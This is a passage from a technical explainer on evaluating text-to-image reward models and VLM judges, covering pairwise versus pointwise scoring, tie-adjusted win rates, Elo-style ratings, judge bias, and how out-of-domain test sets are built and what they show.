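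Both uses depend on the scale staying the same for new images. Jiang and colleagues argue that it often won't, because a judge trained on absolute scores learns the range of quality in its training data and tends to give similar scores to images outside that range. Better generators would then all get similarly high scores, and the judge couldn't tell them apart. They argue that a judge trained on comparisons should have less trouble, because it only has to learn which of two images is better.

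### Narrowing the gap

The simplest improvement is a finer score, such as the expected digit described earlier, which nearly eliminated Qwen3-VL-8B's ties on IsoVRBench. Developers can also train a pointwise judge on human preference pairs so that it learns to separate close images. But if the training always rewards a wider gap between the two scores, it can push scores toward the ends of the scale. This happened when Bai and colleagues tried such a reward, based on the Bradley-Terry model. Song and colleagues saw similar behavior in a text judge, and its training collapsed.

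Both teams solved this with a reward that stops growing. The judge scores each of the two items several times. A score s for the preferred item earns a reward if it exceeds the other item's average score by more than a margin m:

$$s > \bar{s}_{\text{other}} + m$$

The rule for the other item is reversed. Once the scores are far enough apart, widening the gap brings no further benefit. When Song and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise text judges with the same number of sampled judgments, the pairwise versions were only 0.9 to 1.9 points more accurate.

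Averaging several scores for each item also helps. When Song and colleagues' largest judge scored each response once, it gave tied scores to 8.2% of pairs. The tie rate fell to 2.3% with two samples per response and 0.47% with eight. Accuracy, with half credit for ties, rose from 77.2% to 79.6% and then to 81.4%. Averaging must also have corrected some pairs that the judge had ranked in the wrong order, because resolving ties would have added less than 4 points of the 4.2-point gain even if every resolved tie had gone the right way. The gain is much larger than the 1.2 points or less that pairwise judges got from nine votes on MMRB2, although the models and tasks were different.

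Repeated sampling reduces the number of calls saved by scoring images one at a time. Eight scores per image take as many calls as comparing every pair in both orders when there are 9 images, or in one order when there are 17. Below those numbers, comparing pairs takes fewer calls.

A third approach is to have the judge write a rubric for each case before it scores the image, as TRM does. Its checklists typically have 8 to 14 yes-or-no questions, most of them about what the prompt asks for. TRM's half-credit scores of 63.9% on MMRB2 and 68.4% on GenAI-Bench roughly match the 64.5% and 66.1% that its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, gets when judging pairwise. The base model gets only 53.5% and 54.6% when judging pointwise, but TRM also had extra training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rubrics. Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence that writing before scoring helps. Their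 small text judge lost 2.4 points when they trained it to give a score without a written critique.

TRM writes a new checklist for every image, which could bring back the problem of a drifting scale. Two images for the same prompt may be scored on different questions, and one checklist may be harder to satisfy than the other. Kan and colleagues' RubricRM avoids this by looking at both images together and writing a single rubric for them. It gives each criterion a weight, scores both images on it from 0 to 4 and compares the weighted totals. If prompt match counts for 60% and realism for 40%, an image with scores of 4 and 2 gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2.

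RubricRM's larger version, which has the same base model as TRM, scored 72.0% on MMRB2 and 74.1% on GenAI-Bench. These scores are 8.1 and 5.7 points higher than TRM's with half credit. The two teams used different training data, so the format may not account for the whole difference. RubricRM lacks the main practical advantages of pointwise judging because it writes each rubric for a particular pair, and an image's total could change if it were compared with a different image. *AutoRubric-T2I* keeps those advantages by learning one weighted list of rules for all prompts and scoring each image against it separately, but a fixed list can't include the specific requirements of each prompt.

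## Win rates and ratings built from comparisons

Pairwise verdicts can rank generators as well as judges. To compare two generators, a developer gets a verdict, from people or from a judge, on their two images for each prompt. The tie-adjusted win rate turns those verdicts into one number by counting each tie as half a win:

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

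A value of 0.5 means that neither generator is ahead. Some developers report the Good-Same-Bad score instead. With G, S and B for the number of comparisons in which the new generator's output is better, about the same or worse, it is

$$\mathrm{GSB} = \frac{G - B}{G + S + B}$$

The Good-Same-Bad score is the tie-adjusted win rate W on a different scale. If n is the total number of comparisons, then 2W − 1 = (2G + S − n)/n = (G − B)/n, which is the score. RewardDance (Wu et al.) applies it to human verdicts on generated video and reports a best result of +49%. This doesn't mean the videos are 49% better; it corresponds to a win rate of 74.5%.

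Suppose a generator has 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-adjusted win rate | (45 + 15) / 100 | 0.60 |
| Good-Same-Bad score | (45 − 25) / 100 | 0.20 |
| Win rate with ties dropped | 45 / 70 | 0.64 |

The win rate without ties measures only how often the generator wins when there is a winner. A generator with 9 wins, 86 ties and 5 losses would also get 0.64, although its tie-adjusted win rate is only 0.52. In the first example, the rate without ties is higher than the tie-adjusted rate, but its standard error is also larger, at about 5.7 points compared with 4.1. Both rates are about 2.5 standard errors above one half, so the higher one isn't stronger evidence that the generator is better.

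### Win rates of the images a judge selects

Win rates from human comparisons can also be used to evaluate a judge. The judge selects one image from a set, and people compare it with an image that no judge selected. The win rate counts only people's verdicts, so high scores from the judge can't raise it.

Xu and colleagues (2023) had three reward models each select the best of 64 images for a prompt. People then ranked the selected images together with ordinary output from the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often each model's selection beat the ordinary output on two sets of prompts. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

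| Reward model | Prompts from real users | Prompts from a multi-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| PickScore | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ImageReward | 73.3% | 74.4% |

The annotators could give two images the same rank, but the paper doesn't explain how it counted these ties in the win rates. Xu and colleagues probably dropped them, because the unrounded percentages for HPS and PickScore match 39/58 and 70/97. Counting ties as half-wins over a shared set of prompts would normally give both rates the same denominator. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, counting them as half-wins would make ImageReward's win rate 68.7% and HPS's 63.8%.

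Images selected by each of the three reward models clearly did better than unselected images. The order of the top two models is less certain, because their win rates are about one point apart on the first set of prompts, and a rate based on roughly 100 decided comparisons has a standard error of about 4.5 points. ImageReward may also have had an advantage, because the annotators ranked images by the same kind of rules used to produce its training data.

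Newer judges can fail this kind of test. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had VLMs choose among several images for 300 prompts about particular cultures, then checked the choices against human ratings. A four-billion-parameter judge barely beat random choice and did worse than CLIP similarity. It picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of prompts. Its choices were much better on the prompts where reordering changed nothing, but keeping only such stable choices may not help with a judge's successor. An eight-billion-parameter judge had almost no position bias and beat CLIP, and the same filter mostly discarded good choices.

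### From win rates to ratings

Comparing 11 generators with each other produces 55 win rates. Leaderboards usually reduce these to one rating per generator on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Chess ratings change after every game, but a leaderboard can fit all of its comparisons at once. For GenArena, Li and colleagues model the probability that generator i beats generator j as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

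This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with 400 points for odds of ten to one. The fitted ratings are those that make the recorded results most probable, which means maximizing

$$\sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \ln P(i \succ j)$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the number of times i beat j, plus half the number of times they tied. At the best fit, the number of wins that the ratings predict for each generator equals its actual total, including half-wins.

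With only two generators, a win rate of W gives a rating lead of 400 log₁₀(W/(1 − W)), so a 60% win rate gives a lead of 70 points. The top two generators on GenArena's basic editing leaderboard are 97 points apart, which predicts a win rate of about 64% for the higher-rated one.

Like scores for single images, ratings impose one consistent order, even on results that don't fit it. Suppose A gets 60 of 100 points against B, B gets 60 of 100 against C, and A and C get 50 each against each other. The best-fitting ratings put A 23 rating points above B and B 23 above C. They predict that A will beat C 57% of the time, although A and C tied.

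### Ratings with an explicit tie parameter

Counting a tie as half a win for each side lets the ordinary Bradley-Terry model use ties, but it still can't predict how often they will happen. The three-outcome model used to train VideoReward also predicts ties, using a constant θ. Fitting it to the example of 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses gives a θ of about 1.9 and a different rating lead from the one half-wins give.

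| Treatment of ties | Rating lead |
|---|---|
| Half-wins | 70 points |
| Explicit tie parameter | 78 points |
| Ties dropped | 102 points |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how much half-wins shrink a difference if the three-outcome model is correct. They were studying judges of text whose annotators must pick a winner and choose at random when they see no difference. On average, that is the same as giving each side half a win. If Δ is the true difference in Bradley-Terry scores, the ordinary model estimates

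$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the estimate is too close to zero. The error grows with θ. At VideoReward's setting of θ = 5, a true difference of 1 is estimated as 0.58. But a larger true difference always gives a larger estimate, so half-wins don't change the expected order of generators that all meet the same opponents equally often. Half-wins therefore work nearly as well for a leaderboard that only ranks generators, but estimating how often users will notice a difference requires the tie parameter.

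Using a tie parameter also means assuming that tied outputs are equally good. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained video judges on clips that people had marked only as pass or fail. A version that treated two passing clips as half a win each reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a version with an explicit tie parameter. The difference can't be attributed to the formula alone, because the second version also trained on 150,000 pairs of failing clips labeled as ties. Lian and colleagues argue that such labels are often wrong, since one failing clip can be much worse than another.

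GenArena records a tie when the judge's verdicts on the two image orders conflict, so position bias narrows the gaps between ratings. A judge that always picked the first image would give every generator the same rating. The size of a gap depends partly on the judge, so gaps from two judges aren't directly comparable.

### How well GenArena matches human ratings

To test the ratings, Li and colleagues compared them with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on blind human votes, for seven image-editing generators. The table shows how the generators rank under human votes, GenArena's pairwise ratings and average pointwise scores for the same set of prompts.

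| Generator | LMArena | Pairwise ratings | Pointwise scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Bagel | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two orders. If d is the difference between a generator's two ranks and n the number of generators, it is

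$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 8 for the pairwise ratings, which gives a correlation of 0.86, and to 36 for the pointwise scores, which gives 0.36. Li and colleagues conclude that switching from scoring to comparing is the key to matching human perception.

Seven generators are too few to precisely measure the difference between the pairwise and pointwise correlations. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 0.98 for the pairwise correlation and from −0.5 to 0.9 for the pointwise one. Still, the pairwise ratings appear to follow human preference, because a random order would reach a correlation of 0.86 only about 1% of the time.

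The two arms also used different judges, with Qwen3-VL-8B making the pairwise comparisons and GPT-4.1 giving the pointwise scores. Li and colleagues scored only FLUX.2 themselves and took the other six pointwise scores from three other papers, whose test conditions may have differed. Nano Banana's score, for example, comes from a different paper than the scores of the top two generators in the pointwise ranking. If Nano Banana had ranked first, the pointwise correlation would have been 0.61. A fair test would have one judge evaluate the same images in both formats.

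GenArena's full leaderboard is better evidence that the ratings work, although it has no pointwise scoring for comparison. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, agreed with human labels on 68.0% of pairs in a separate test. The next table shows the judge's accuracy on each kind of editing and how well the resulting ratings correlate with LMArena's.

| Task | Judge's accuracy | Generators shared with LMArena | Rank correlation |
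|---|---|---|---|
| Basic editing | 68.1% | 11 | 0.87 |
| Editing that needs reasoning | 70.8% | 11 | 0.80 |
| Combining several reference images | 66.3% | 9 | 0.50 |

The judge's accuracy is similar on all three tasks, but the correlation is much lower on the third. Li and colleagues think this is because LMArena's prompts are simpler than theirs. That is plausible, since LMArena has one ranking for all three comparisons and may not reflect how people would vote on combined images.

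### Random and systematic errors

Random errors may not change a ranking, but errors that favor one generator can. Suppose people prefer generator A on 600 of 1,000 prompts and generator B on the other 400, and two judges are each 70% accurate.

| | Judge 1: random errors | Judge 2: favors B's style |
|---|---|---|
| Right when people prefer A | 70% | 60% |
| Right when people prefer B | 70% | 85% |
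| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Verdicts for A | 540 | 420 |
| Verdicts for B | 460 | 580 |

Judge 1 gets the order right but understates A's lead, with a win rate of 54% instead of 60%. Judge 2 puts the wrong generator first. In general, if a judge is right on a share a of the pairs where people prefer A and a share b of those where they prefer B, its win rate for A is

$$W_{\text{judge}} = W a + (1-W)(1-b)$$

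When a and b are equal and above one half, the judge's win rate is always on the same side of one half as the human win rate, so more prompts make the ranking more reliable. Judge 1 would put B ahead about 20% of the time with 100 prompts, but less than 1% of the time with 1,000. For Judge 2, more prompts would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Given several thousand prompts, even a judge with 55% accuracy and purely random errors would be better than Judge 2 at ranking A and B.

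Random errors may be one reason GenArena's ratings are closer together than human ones. In the test with seven generators, GenArena's highest and lowest ratings are 172 points apart, compared with 311 on LMArena. Ties from conflicting verdicts would also bring the ratings closer together.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives a real example of systematic error. Bhatnagar compared two ways of getting a correct image for each of 398 prompts. In one, a VLM selected the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the other, a version of that generator trained with reinforcement learning produced a single image. People and two automatic judges marked the same images as correct or incorrect.

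| Marked by | Best of 16 | Trained generator | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 points |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 points |
| VLM | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 points |

The detector roughly doubled the human gap and the VLM removed it, even though the detector agreed with people on about 86% of the images and the VLM on about 89%. The VLM passed 95.0% of the correct images from both sources, but it also passed 34.7% of the incorrect best-of-16 images and only 18.8% of the trained generator's incorrect images. Bhatnagar argues that the incorrect best-of-16 images tended to have mistakes that VLMs overlook because another VLM had selected them. The detector passed 89.7% of the trained generator's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images. It resembles the reward used to train that generator and checks colors the same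 way. The evidence is stronger for the VLM's error, which remained statistically significant after a correction for the study's many tests.

A judge can make systematic errors without preferring any particular generator. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a VLM judge agreed well with people about whether images matched their prompts, but was too lenient about unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. Such a judge would overrate any generator that makes these mistakes more often than its rivals.

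### Do judges favor particular generators?

Many benchmarks use a VLM judge from a company that also sells an image generator, so the judge might favor that company's images. The most detailed test of this kind of bias used captions rather than generated images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs write captions for 4,500 photographs, then had every model score every caption.

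A model that gives its own captions high scores is not necessarily biased toward them, because the captions may be good or the model may score all captions highly. Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a table with one row for each caption writer and one column for each judge. They rescaled each column to have the same mean and spread, which removes differences in how highly the judges score overall, and then rescaled each row in the same way, which removes differences in caption quality. After these adjustments, a positive number in the cell where a model judges its own captions means that it rates them higher than the other judges do.

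All 12 models had a positive self-preference score. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. Some models also favored related models, such as others in the LLaVA family. The method shows the direction of the bias better than its practical size. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference score, 3.02, close to the maximum of about 3.3 for a row of 12, but the rescaling can turn a small difference in raw scores into a large number if the other judges agree closely. The method also measures quality by the judges' shared opinion, without human ratings.

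Some text judges favor their own answers and others underrate them. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own output and nine disfavored it. *EduIllustrate* (2026) tested illustrated explanations, which are closer to image generation than plain text is. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both overrated their own explanations, GPT-5 by more, but the top two places in the ranking were the same under either judge.

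These results may not carry over to text-to-image judging. Koyama and colleagues suspect that models favor text they would have been likely to write themselves. A VLM that only writes text could not have produced the images it judges, even if the image generator comes from the same company, though the two could still share training data or preferences. No equivalent of the caption study seems to exist for image generators.

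The available evidence on images shows little favoritism by judges toward their own developer's generators. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a test of generating images from several reference pictures, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, and both ranked the generators in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 averaged 7.55 from GPT-5 and 7.65 from Gemini, while Qwen-Image-2511 averaged 4.84 and 5.04. The gap between the two generators was therefore only 0.1 points wider when GPT-5 was the judge. Comparing the two judges can't detect a preference they share.

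GenArena's leaderboard allows a similar check because its judge belongs to the Qwen family. In basic editing, the judge ranked Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 second and Qwen-Image-Edit eighth among the 11 shared generators, while LMArena's voters ranked them third and sixth. When the task was to combine reference images, the judge ranked Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 seventh of nine, while the voters ranked it third. The largest disagreement was over OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which the judge ranked second in that task and the voters ranked eighth. The judge may favor that generator's style, or, as Li and colleagues' explanation implies, the generator may have a real strength that LMArena's simpler prompts don't show.

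Human preference pairs could show whether a judge favors a particular generator. A researcher would compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where humans preferred that generator's image with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the other image. MMRB2 is too small for a precise comparison. Only about 430 of its 1,000 text-to-image pairs contain images from two different generators, which leaves an average of about 107 pairs for each of the eight generators. The standard error of the difference between the two accuracies would be around 9 percentage points, so a researcher could detect only a strong preference.

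## How out-of-domain test sets are built and what they show

A judge that is accurate on images from current generators may be less accurate on images from later ones, because they look different from the images it was trained on. A test set is in-domain for a judge if its pairs come from the same sources as the judge's training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. The same test set can therefore be in-domain for one judge and out-of-domain for another. The terms barely apply to a prompted VLM such as GPT-5, because outsiders don't know what is in its training data.

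A test set can also be unfamiliar in some respects and familiar in others.

| What can shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | From short user requests to prompts that require world knowledge |
| Generators | From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image |
| Annotators and instructions | From website visitors to professionals with a detailed form |
| Criteria | From overall preference to how readable the text is |
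| Type of image | From portraits to posters |

The easiest test set to build is a random share of the training pairs, held out before training. Because these pairs come from the same distribution as the rest, they show little beyond whether the judge has memorized its training pairs. Suppose one generator in the data is much stronger than the others and wins 80% of its comparisons. A judge that learned only to recognize that generator's style would be right on about 80% of the held-out pairs that include its images, but would be guessing on pairs from two new generators.

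### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which shift hurts a judge, a researcher can start from the held-out pairs and change one thing at a time. To test a new generator, the researcher runs the same prompts through it and gives the images to the same annotators with the same form. To test new prompts, the researcher runs them through the old generators. Testing new annotators or criteria doesn't require new images, because other people can label the existing pairs, or the original annotators can answer a different question about them. The type of image is the hardest to isolate, because a request for a poster, for example, is also a new kind of prompt.

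Shifts can also interact, as in this invented example of a judge's accuracy.

| | Familiar generators | New generators |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 76% | 70% |
| New prompts | 72% | 59% |

Accuracy drops 6 points with new generators alone and 4 points with new prompts alone, but 17 points with both. A test that changed both at once would measure only the 17-point drop, not the separate effects.

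A judge's accuracy can fall on an out-of-domain test set because the pairs are harder, as well as because the images are unfamiliar. Two images from a strong generator may be so close in quality that people disagree about them too. To check for this, fresh annotators can label both the in-domain and out-of-domain sets. If the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 66% while the annotators' accuracy falls from 85% to 79%, roughly 6 of the judge's 9 lost points reflect harder pairs.

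MMRB2 nearly isolates the effect of the prompts, because Hu and colleagues used the same pool of generators and the same annotation form for prompts from five benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 77.4% of the 93 pairs with prompts from RealUnify, and on 61.7% of the 111 pairs with prompts from WISE, which tests world knowledge. Of the 16 judges compared on both sources, 14 did worse on WISE. The gaps between judges also changed. Qwen3-VL-30B trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.5 points overall but by only 0.4 on WISE. The sizes of these differences are uncertain, because accuracies on groups this small have standard errors of 4 to 5 points and the VLM filter may have removed more pairs from one source than from another.

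### RewardDance's two test sets

Wu and colleagues built an in-domain and an out-of-domain test set for RewardDance, the judge whose reward is the probability of the word "yes". The in-domain set has 2,500 pairs held back from the data for the judge's second training stage. The out-of-domain set has over 4,000 pairs sampled from public datasets, including those of ImageReward and HPS. The table shows accuracy for five sizes of the judge.

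| Parameters | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% |

Four of the five judges did better on the out-of-domain pairs, probably because those pairs are easier. They come from public datasets published in 2023, when generators made more obvious mistakes. The set therefore tests judges on older images than those they have seen, whereas developers mostly need to know how a judge will handle better ones.

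Increasing the judge's size from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds 9.5 points of accuracy on the first set and nothing on the second. In-domain accuracy does not rise steadily with size, since it falls by 4 points, about three standard errors, between 2 and 4 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues consider out-of-domain accuracy the better guide to how useful a judge will be in training.

RewardDance doesn't report how many of the 4,000 pairs came from each dataset, and the mix could matter a lot. Published reward models rarely get more than 68% of ImageReward's test pairs right. If half the sample came from ImageReward and the largest RewardDance model got 68% of that half right, it would have needed about 94% on the other half to reach 80.9% overall. Unless RewardDance is far better than other judges on ImageReward pairs, the sample probably has few of them or unusually clear ones.

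This second set is at least partly in-domain for ImageReward and HPS, so ranking them against RewardDance on it would give them an advantage. No single collection of pairs can be out-of-domain for every judge, so a fair comparison needs several collections and a record of each judge's training data.

### How large is the home advantage?

*DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of several reward models on the test sets of four datasets, with the dataset each model was trained on in bold.

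| Judge | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | **65.1%** | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | **70.5%** | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | **83.3%** | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | **76.9%** |

The ImageRewardDB column is identical to the results of Su and colleagues, and HPSv2's scores on Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 match those in the HPSv3 paper, so some of these numbers may come from the same source.

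Subtracting a judge's away score from its home score doesn't measure the home advantage. PickScore gets 70.5% at home and 79.8% on HPD v2, because HPD v2 is the easiest of the four sets for every judge in the table. A better method uses two judges and both of their home sets. Let $a_{XY}$ be the accuracy of judge X on the home set of judge Y. The average home advantage of judges A and B is then

$$H = \frac{(a_{AA} - a_{BA}) + (a_{BB} - a_{AB})}{2}$$

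Each bracket compares the two judges on one set, so the set's difficulty cancels. Any constant advantage one judge has over the other also cancels, because it enters the brackets with opposite signs. PickScore beats HPSv2 by 6.7 points on Pick-a-Pic and loses by 3.5 on HPD v2, which makes H about 5.1 points. H is about 6.5 points for PickScore and ImageReward, and about 4.4 for HPSv2 and ImageReward. HPSv3 doesn't fit this calculation well because HPDv3 extends the HPD series, so HPD v2 is probably in-domain for HPSv3 too.

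An advantage of 4 to 6 points on test data from the same source as the training data is larger than many of the leads that papers report for a new judge. For example, DyCoRM, a judge trained by Qian and colleagues, beats HPSv3 by 5.9 points (79.1% to 73.2%) on DyCoBench-1K, a benchmark they took from the same dataset as the training pairs. On the four outside datasets, its accuracy ranges from 0.3 points below HPSv3's to 0.6 points above.

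### Older reward models on MMRB2

MMRB2 is out-of-domain for these reward models because it has newer generators, harder prompts, and different annotators and instructions. One way to see how much of a judge's training carries over is to compare its lead over CLIPScore, which has had no preference training, on in-domain test sets and on MMRB2. The in-domain figures come from Qian and colleagues, and the MMRB2 figures come from Hu and colleagues.

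| Judge | Accuracy at home | Lead over CLIPScore at home | Accuracy on MMRB2 | Lead over CLIPScore on MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 8.0 | 54.0% | 3.0 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 18.2 | 54.7% | 3.7 |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 9.7 | 58.6% | 7.6 |
| UnifiedReward | | | 59.8% | 8.8 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 28.3 | 60.2% | 9.2 |

On MMRB2, PickScore keeps more than three quarters of its lead over the CLIP baseline, while HPSv2 keeps only a fifth. These fractions are rough because the two teams may have used different versions of CLIP, but that wouldn't explain a loss as large as HPSv2's. Someone who chose between these two judges by their scores on their own test sets would have picked the one that does worse on MMRB2.

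Hu and colleagues conclude that preference training substantially improves accuracy. They compare UnifiedReward's 59.8% with the 50.4% that its parent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gets when prompted to pick the better image. But VQAScore, which uses the same parent without preference training, gets 58.3% by computing its score from the model's output probabilities instead of asking for a written verdict. Most of the nine-point gain could therefore come from the scoring method. UnifiedReward's 1.5-point lead over VQAScore is about the size of the standard error on 1,000 pairs.

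### Two reversals

The ranking of judges also changes between benchmarks. The table shows two cases, the first between GenAI-Bench's arena votes and MMRB2, and the second between ImageRewardDB and MMRB2.

| Judges | Older benchmark | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% to 66.2% | 60.2% to 70.5% |
| HPSv2 and PickScore | 65.7% to 61.6% | 54.7% to 58.6% |

In Bai and colleagues' results for the first pair of judges, HPSv3 goes from a lead of 4.6 points to a deficit of 10.3, a swing far too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs. The second reversal is less certain, because PickScore leads by only 39 pairs on MMRB2. An advantage from training on the same dataset can't explain it, though, since neither judge was trained on ImageRewardDB or MMRB2.

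Hu and colleagues' explanation is that older reward models were trained on the output of weaker generators. This is plausible, but MMRB2 differs from the older benchmarks in other ways that could have the same effect.

The VLM filter is one of them. It probably accounts for part of the drop from the in-domain scores, but it doesn't explain the first reversal well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro helped run the filter and any bias in the filter should work against that model.

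Another possible explanation is that more than half of the pairs contain two images from the same generator. Being able to tell strong generators from weak ones doesn't help a judge on these pairs. Even the best prompted VLMs are 5 to 12 points less accurate on them than on pairs from two generators. Hu and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the trained reward models, so HPSv3's 60.2% could be 60% on both kinds of pair, or 70% on pairs from two generators and 53% on pairs from one. In the second case, HPSv3 could still rank new generators but would be barely better than chance at choosing between images from the same generator.

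The criteria may matter most. MMRB2's prompts involve composition, reasoning and written text, and the first question on its form is whether the image follows the prompt. VQAScore measures only the match to the prompt, yet it scores within two points of HPSv3, which suggests that many of the labels depend on that match. HPSv3 also appears to have lost some of its visual skill during preference training, as Su and colleagues found, which would put it at a disadvantage against Gemini 2.5 Pro on such prompts. ImageReward is a partial counterexample, because its annotators emphasized the match to the prompt and it still came last of the five. But it is older and smaller and handles spatial relations poorly, so its low score doesn't rule out this explanation.

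Results on DyCoBench-1K suggest that newer generators don't fully explain why older reward models do badly on other test sets. Its images come from 14 generators, including GPT-Image-1, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image, and its 822 pairs have labels for overall preference. Qian and colleagues report 71.6% accuracy for HPSv2 and 67.2% for ImageReward, both ahead of GPT-5's 65.5%.

However, the numbers are doubtful. All 16 rival judges are exactly 1.6 points more accurate when people preferred the second image than when they preferred the first, which is very unlikely in independent measurements. On the outside datasets, every general model's reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is exactly 0.030 below its accuracy. With two equally common labels, GPT-5's accuracy of 57.4% would give a kappa of about 0.15, but the reported value is 0.544. Until someone reruns this comparison,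 it is weak evidence against the generator explanation.

A direct test would run MMRB2's prompts through both old and new generators, skip the VLM filter, and have one group of annotators label all the images. If HPSv3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the old images and lost on the new ones, the generators would be the cause. If it lost on both, the prompts or the criteria would be more likely causes.

### Adding images from a stronger generator

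Retraining a judge on newer images is another way to test the generator explanation. *HPSv3++* extends HPSv3 with pairs of images from Qwen-Image, a generator whose images HPDv3 doesn't contain. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, as they would when a judge selects images or supplies rewards in training. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of alignment methods that images from the current generator are more relevant but harder to collect than images from older or outside generators.

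The finished model gets 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, 5.5 points more than HPSv3, and 86.7% on HPDv3, 9.8 points more. On the older ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic test sets, it scores about 1 and 2 points lower than HPSv3. The model seems better than HPSv3 at judging images from newer generators, but slightly worse on images from older ones.

The results for each training stage make that reading less convincing. Training starts from a version of HPSv3 built on a newer VLM. The first stage adds the new labels, and the second adds unlabeled images from four generators of differing strength, along with a component that estimates how capable the generator is.

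| Test set | Start | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| New pairs, how the image looks | 67.2% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| New pairs, match to the prompt | 67.4% | 79.8% | 88.1% |

The new labels raised accuracy on the new pairs by 7.5 and 12.4 points and lowered it on HPDv3 by about one, as expected, since a model usually does better on data like its training data. The large gain on HPDv3 came only in the second stage. The labels for that stage came from the new dataset according to the paper's text, but from HPDv3 according to a diagram caption. Either way, HPDv3 is in-domain for a model that descends from HPSv3. The improvement on GenAI-Bench is better evidence that the judge generalizes, but those votes date from 2024, before Qwen-Image existed, so it doesn't show that the judge handles newer generators better.

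*HPSv3++* also proposes a way to detect unfamiliar images without labels. The starting model had seen images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not from Qwen-Image. When it scored several images of one prompt, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.79 for Qwen-Image. After the first stage, the figures were 3.65 and 5.63. A narrow spread could therefore indicate that a judge is out of its domain, but it could also mean that the images are similar, as a strong generator's often are. A judge can also spread its scores widely and still put the images in the wrong order. Developers can use the spread to decide where to collect labels, but not as a substitute for them.

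### Posters and other kinds of image

A judge can be out-of-domain even on images from a generator in its training data. HPDv3, the largest of the public datasets described here, consists mainly of characters (29.4%), architecture (18.9%) and art (18.2%), with only 9.9% design. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PosterReward* that judges trained on such data focus on an image's general look and overlook typography and layout. A poster with an attractive background and a misspelled title would then get too high a score.

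The training set for one poster judge contains 70,000 pairs labeled by VLMs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V compared each pair in both orders, and the dataset includes the pairs on which they reached a consensus. The accompanying test set, PosterRewardBench, has human labels. Using human labels for the test is sensible because, with VLM labels, a judge would score higher by copying the VLMs' mistakes, and the VLMs themselves would have an unfair advantage. This choice also means that even a judge made specifically for posters is tested on labels from different annotators than those it was trained on.

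Whether posters are a new domain for a reward model depends on the kind of poster. Lai and colleagues used HPSv3 as a first filter for film posters because these contain many portraits and resemble its training data. They didn't use it for commercial and public-service designs. If a test set mixed the two groups, HPSv3's score would average its results on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images.

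### Leakage

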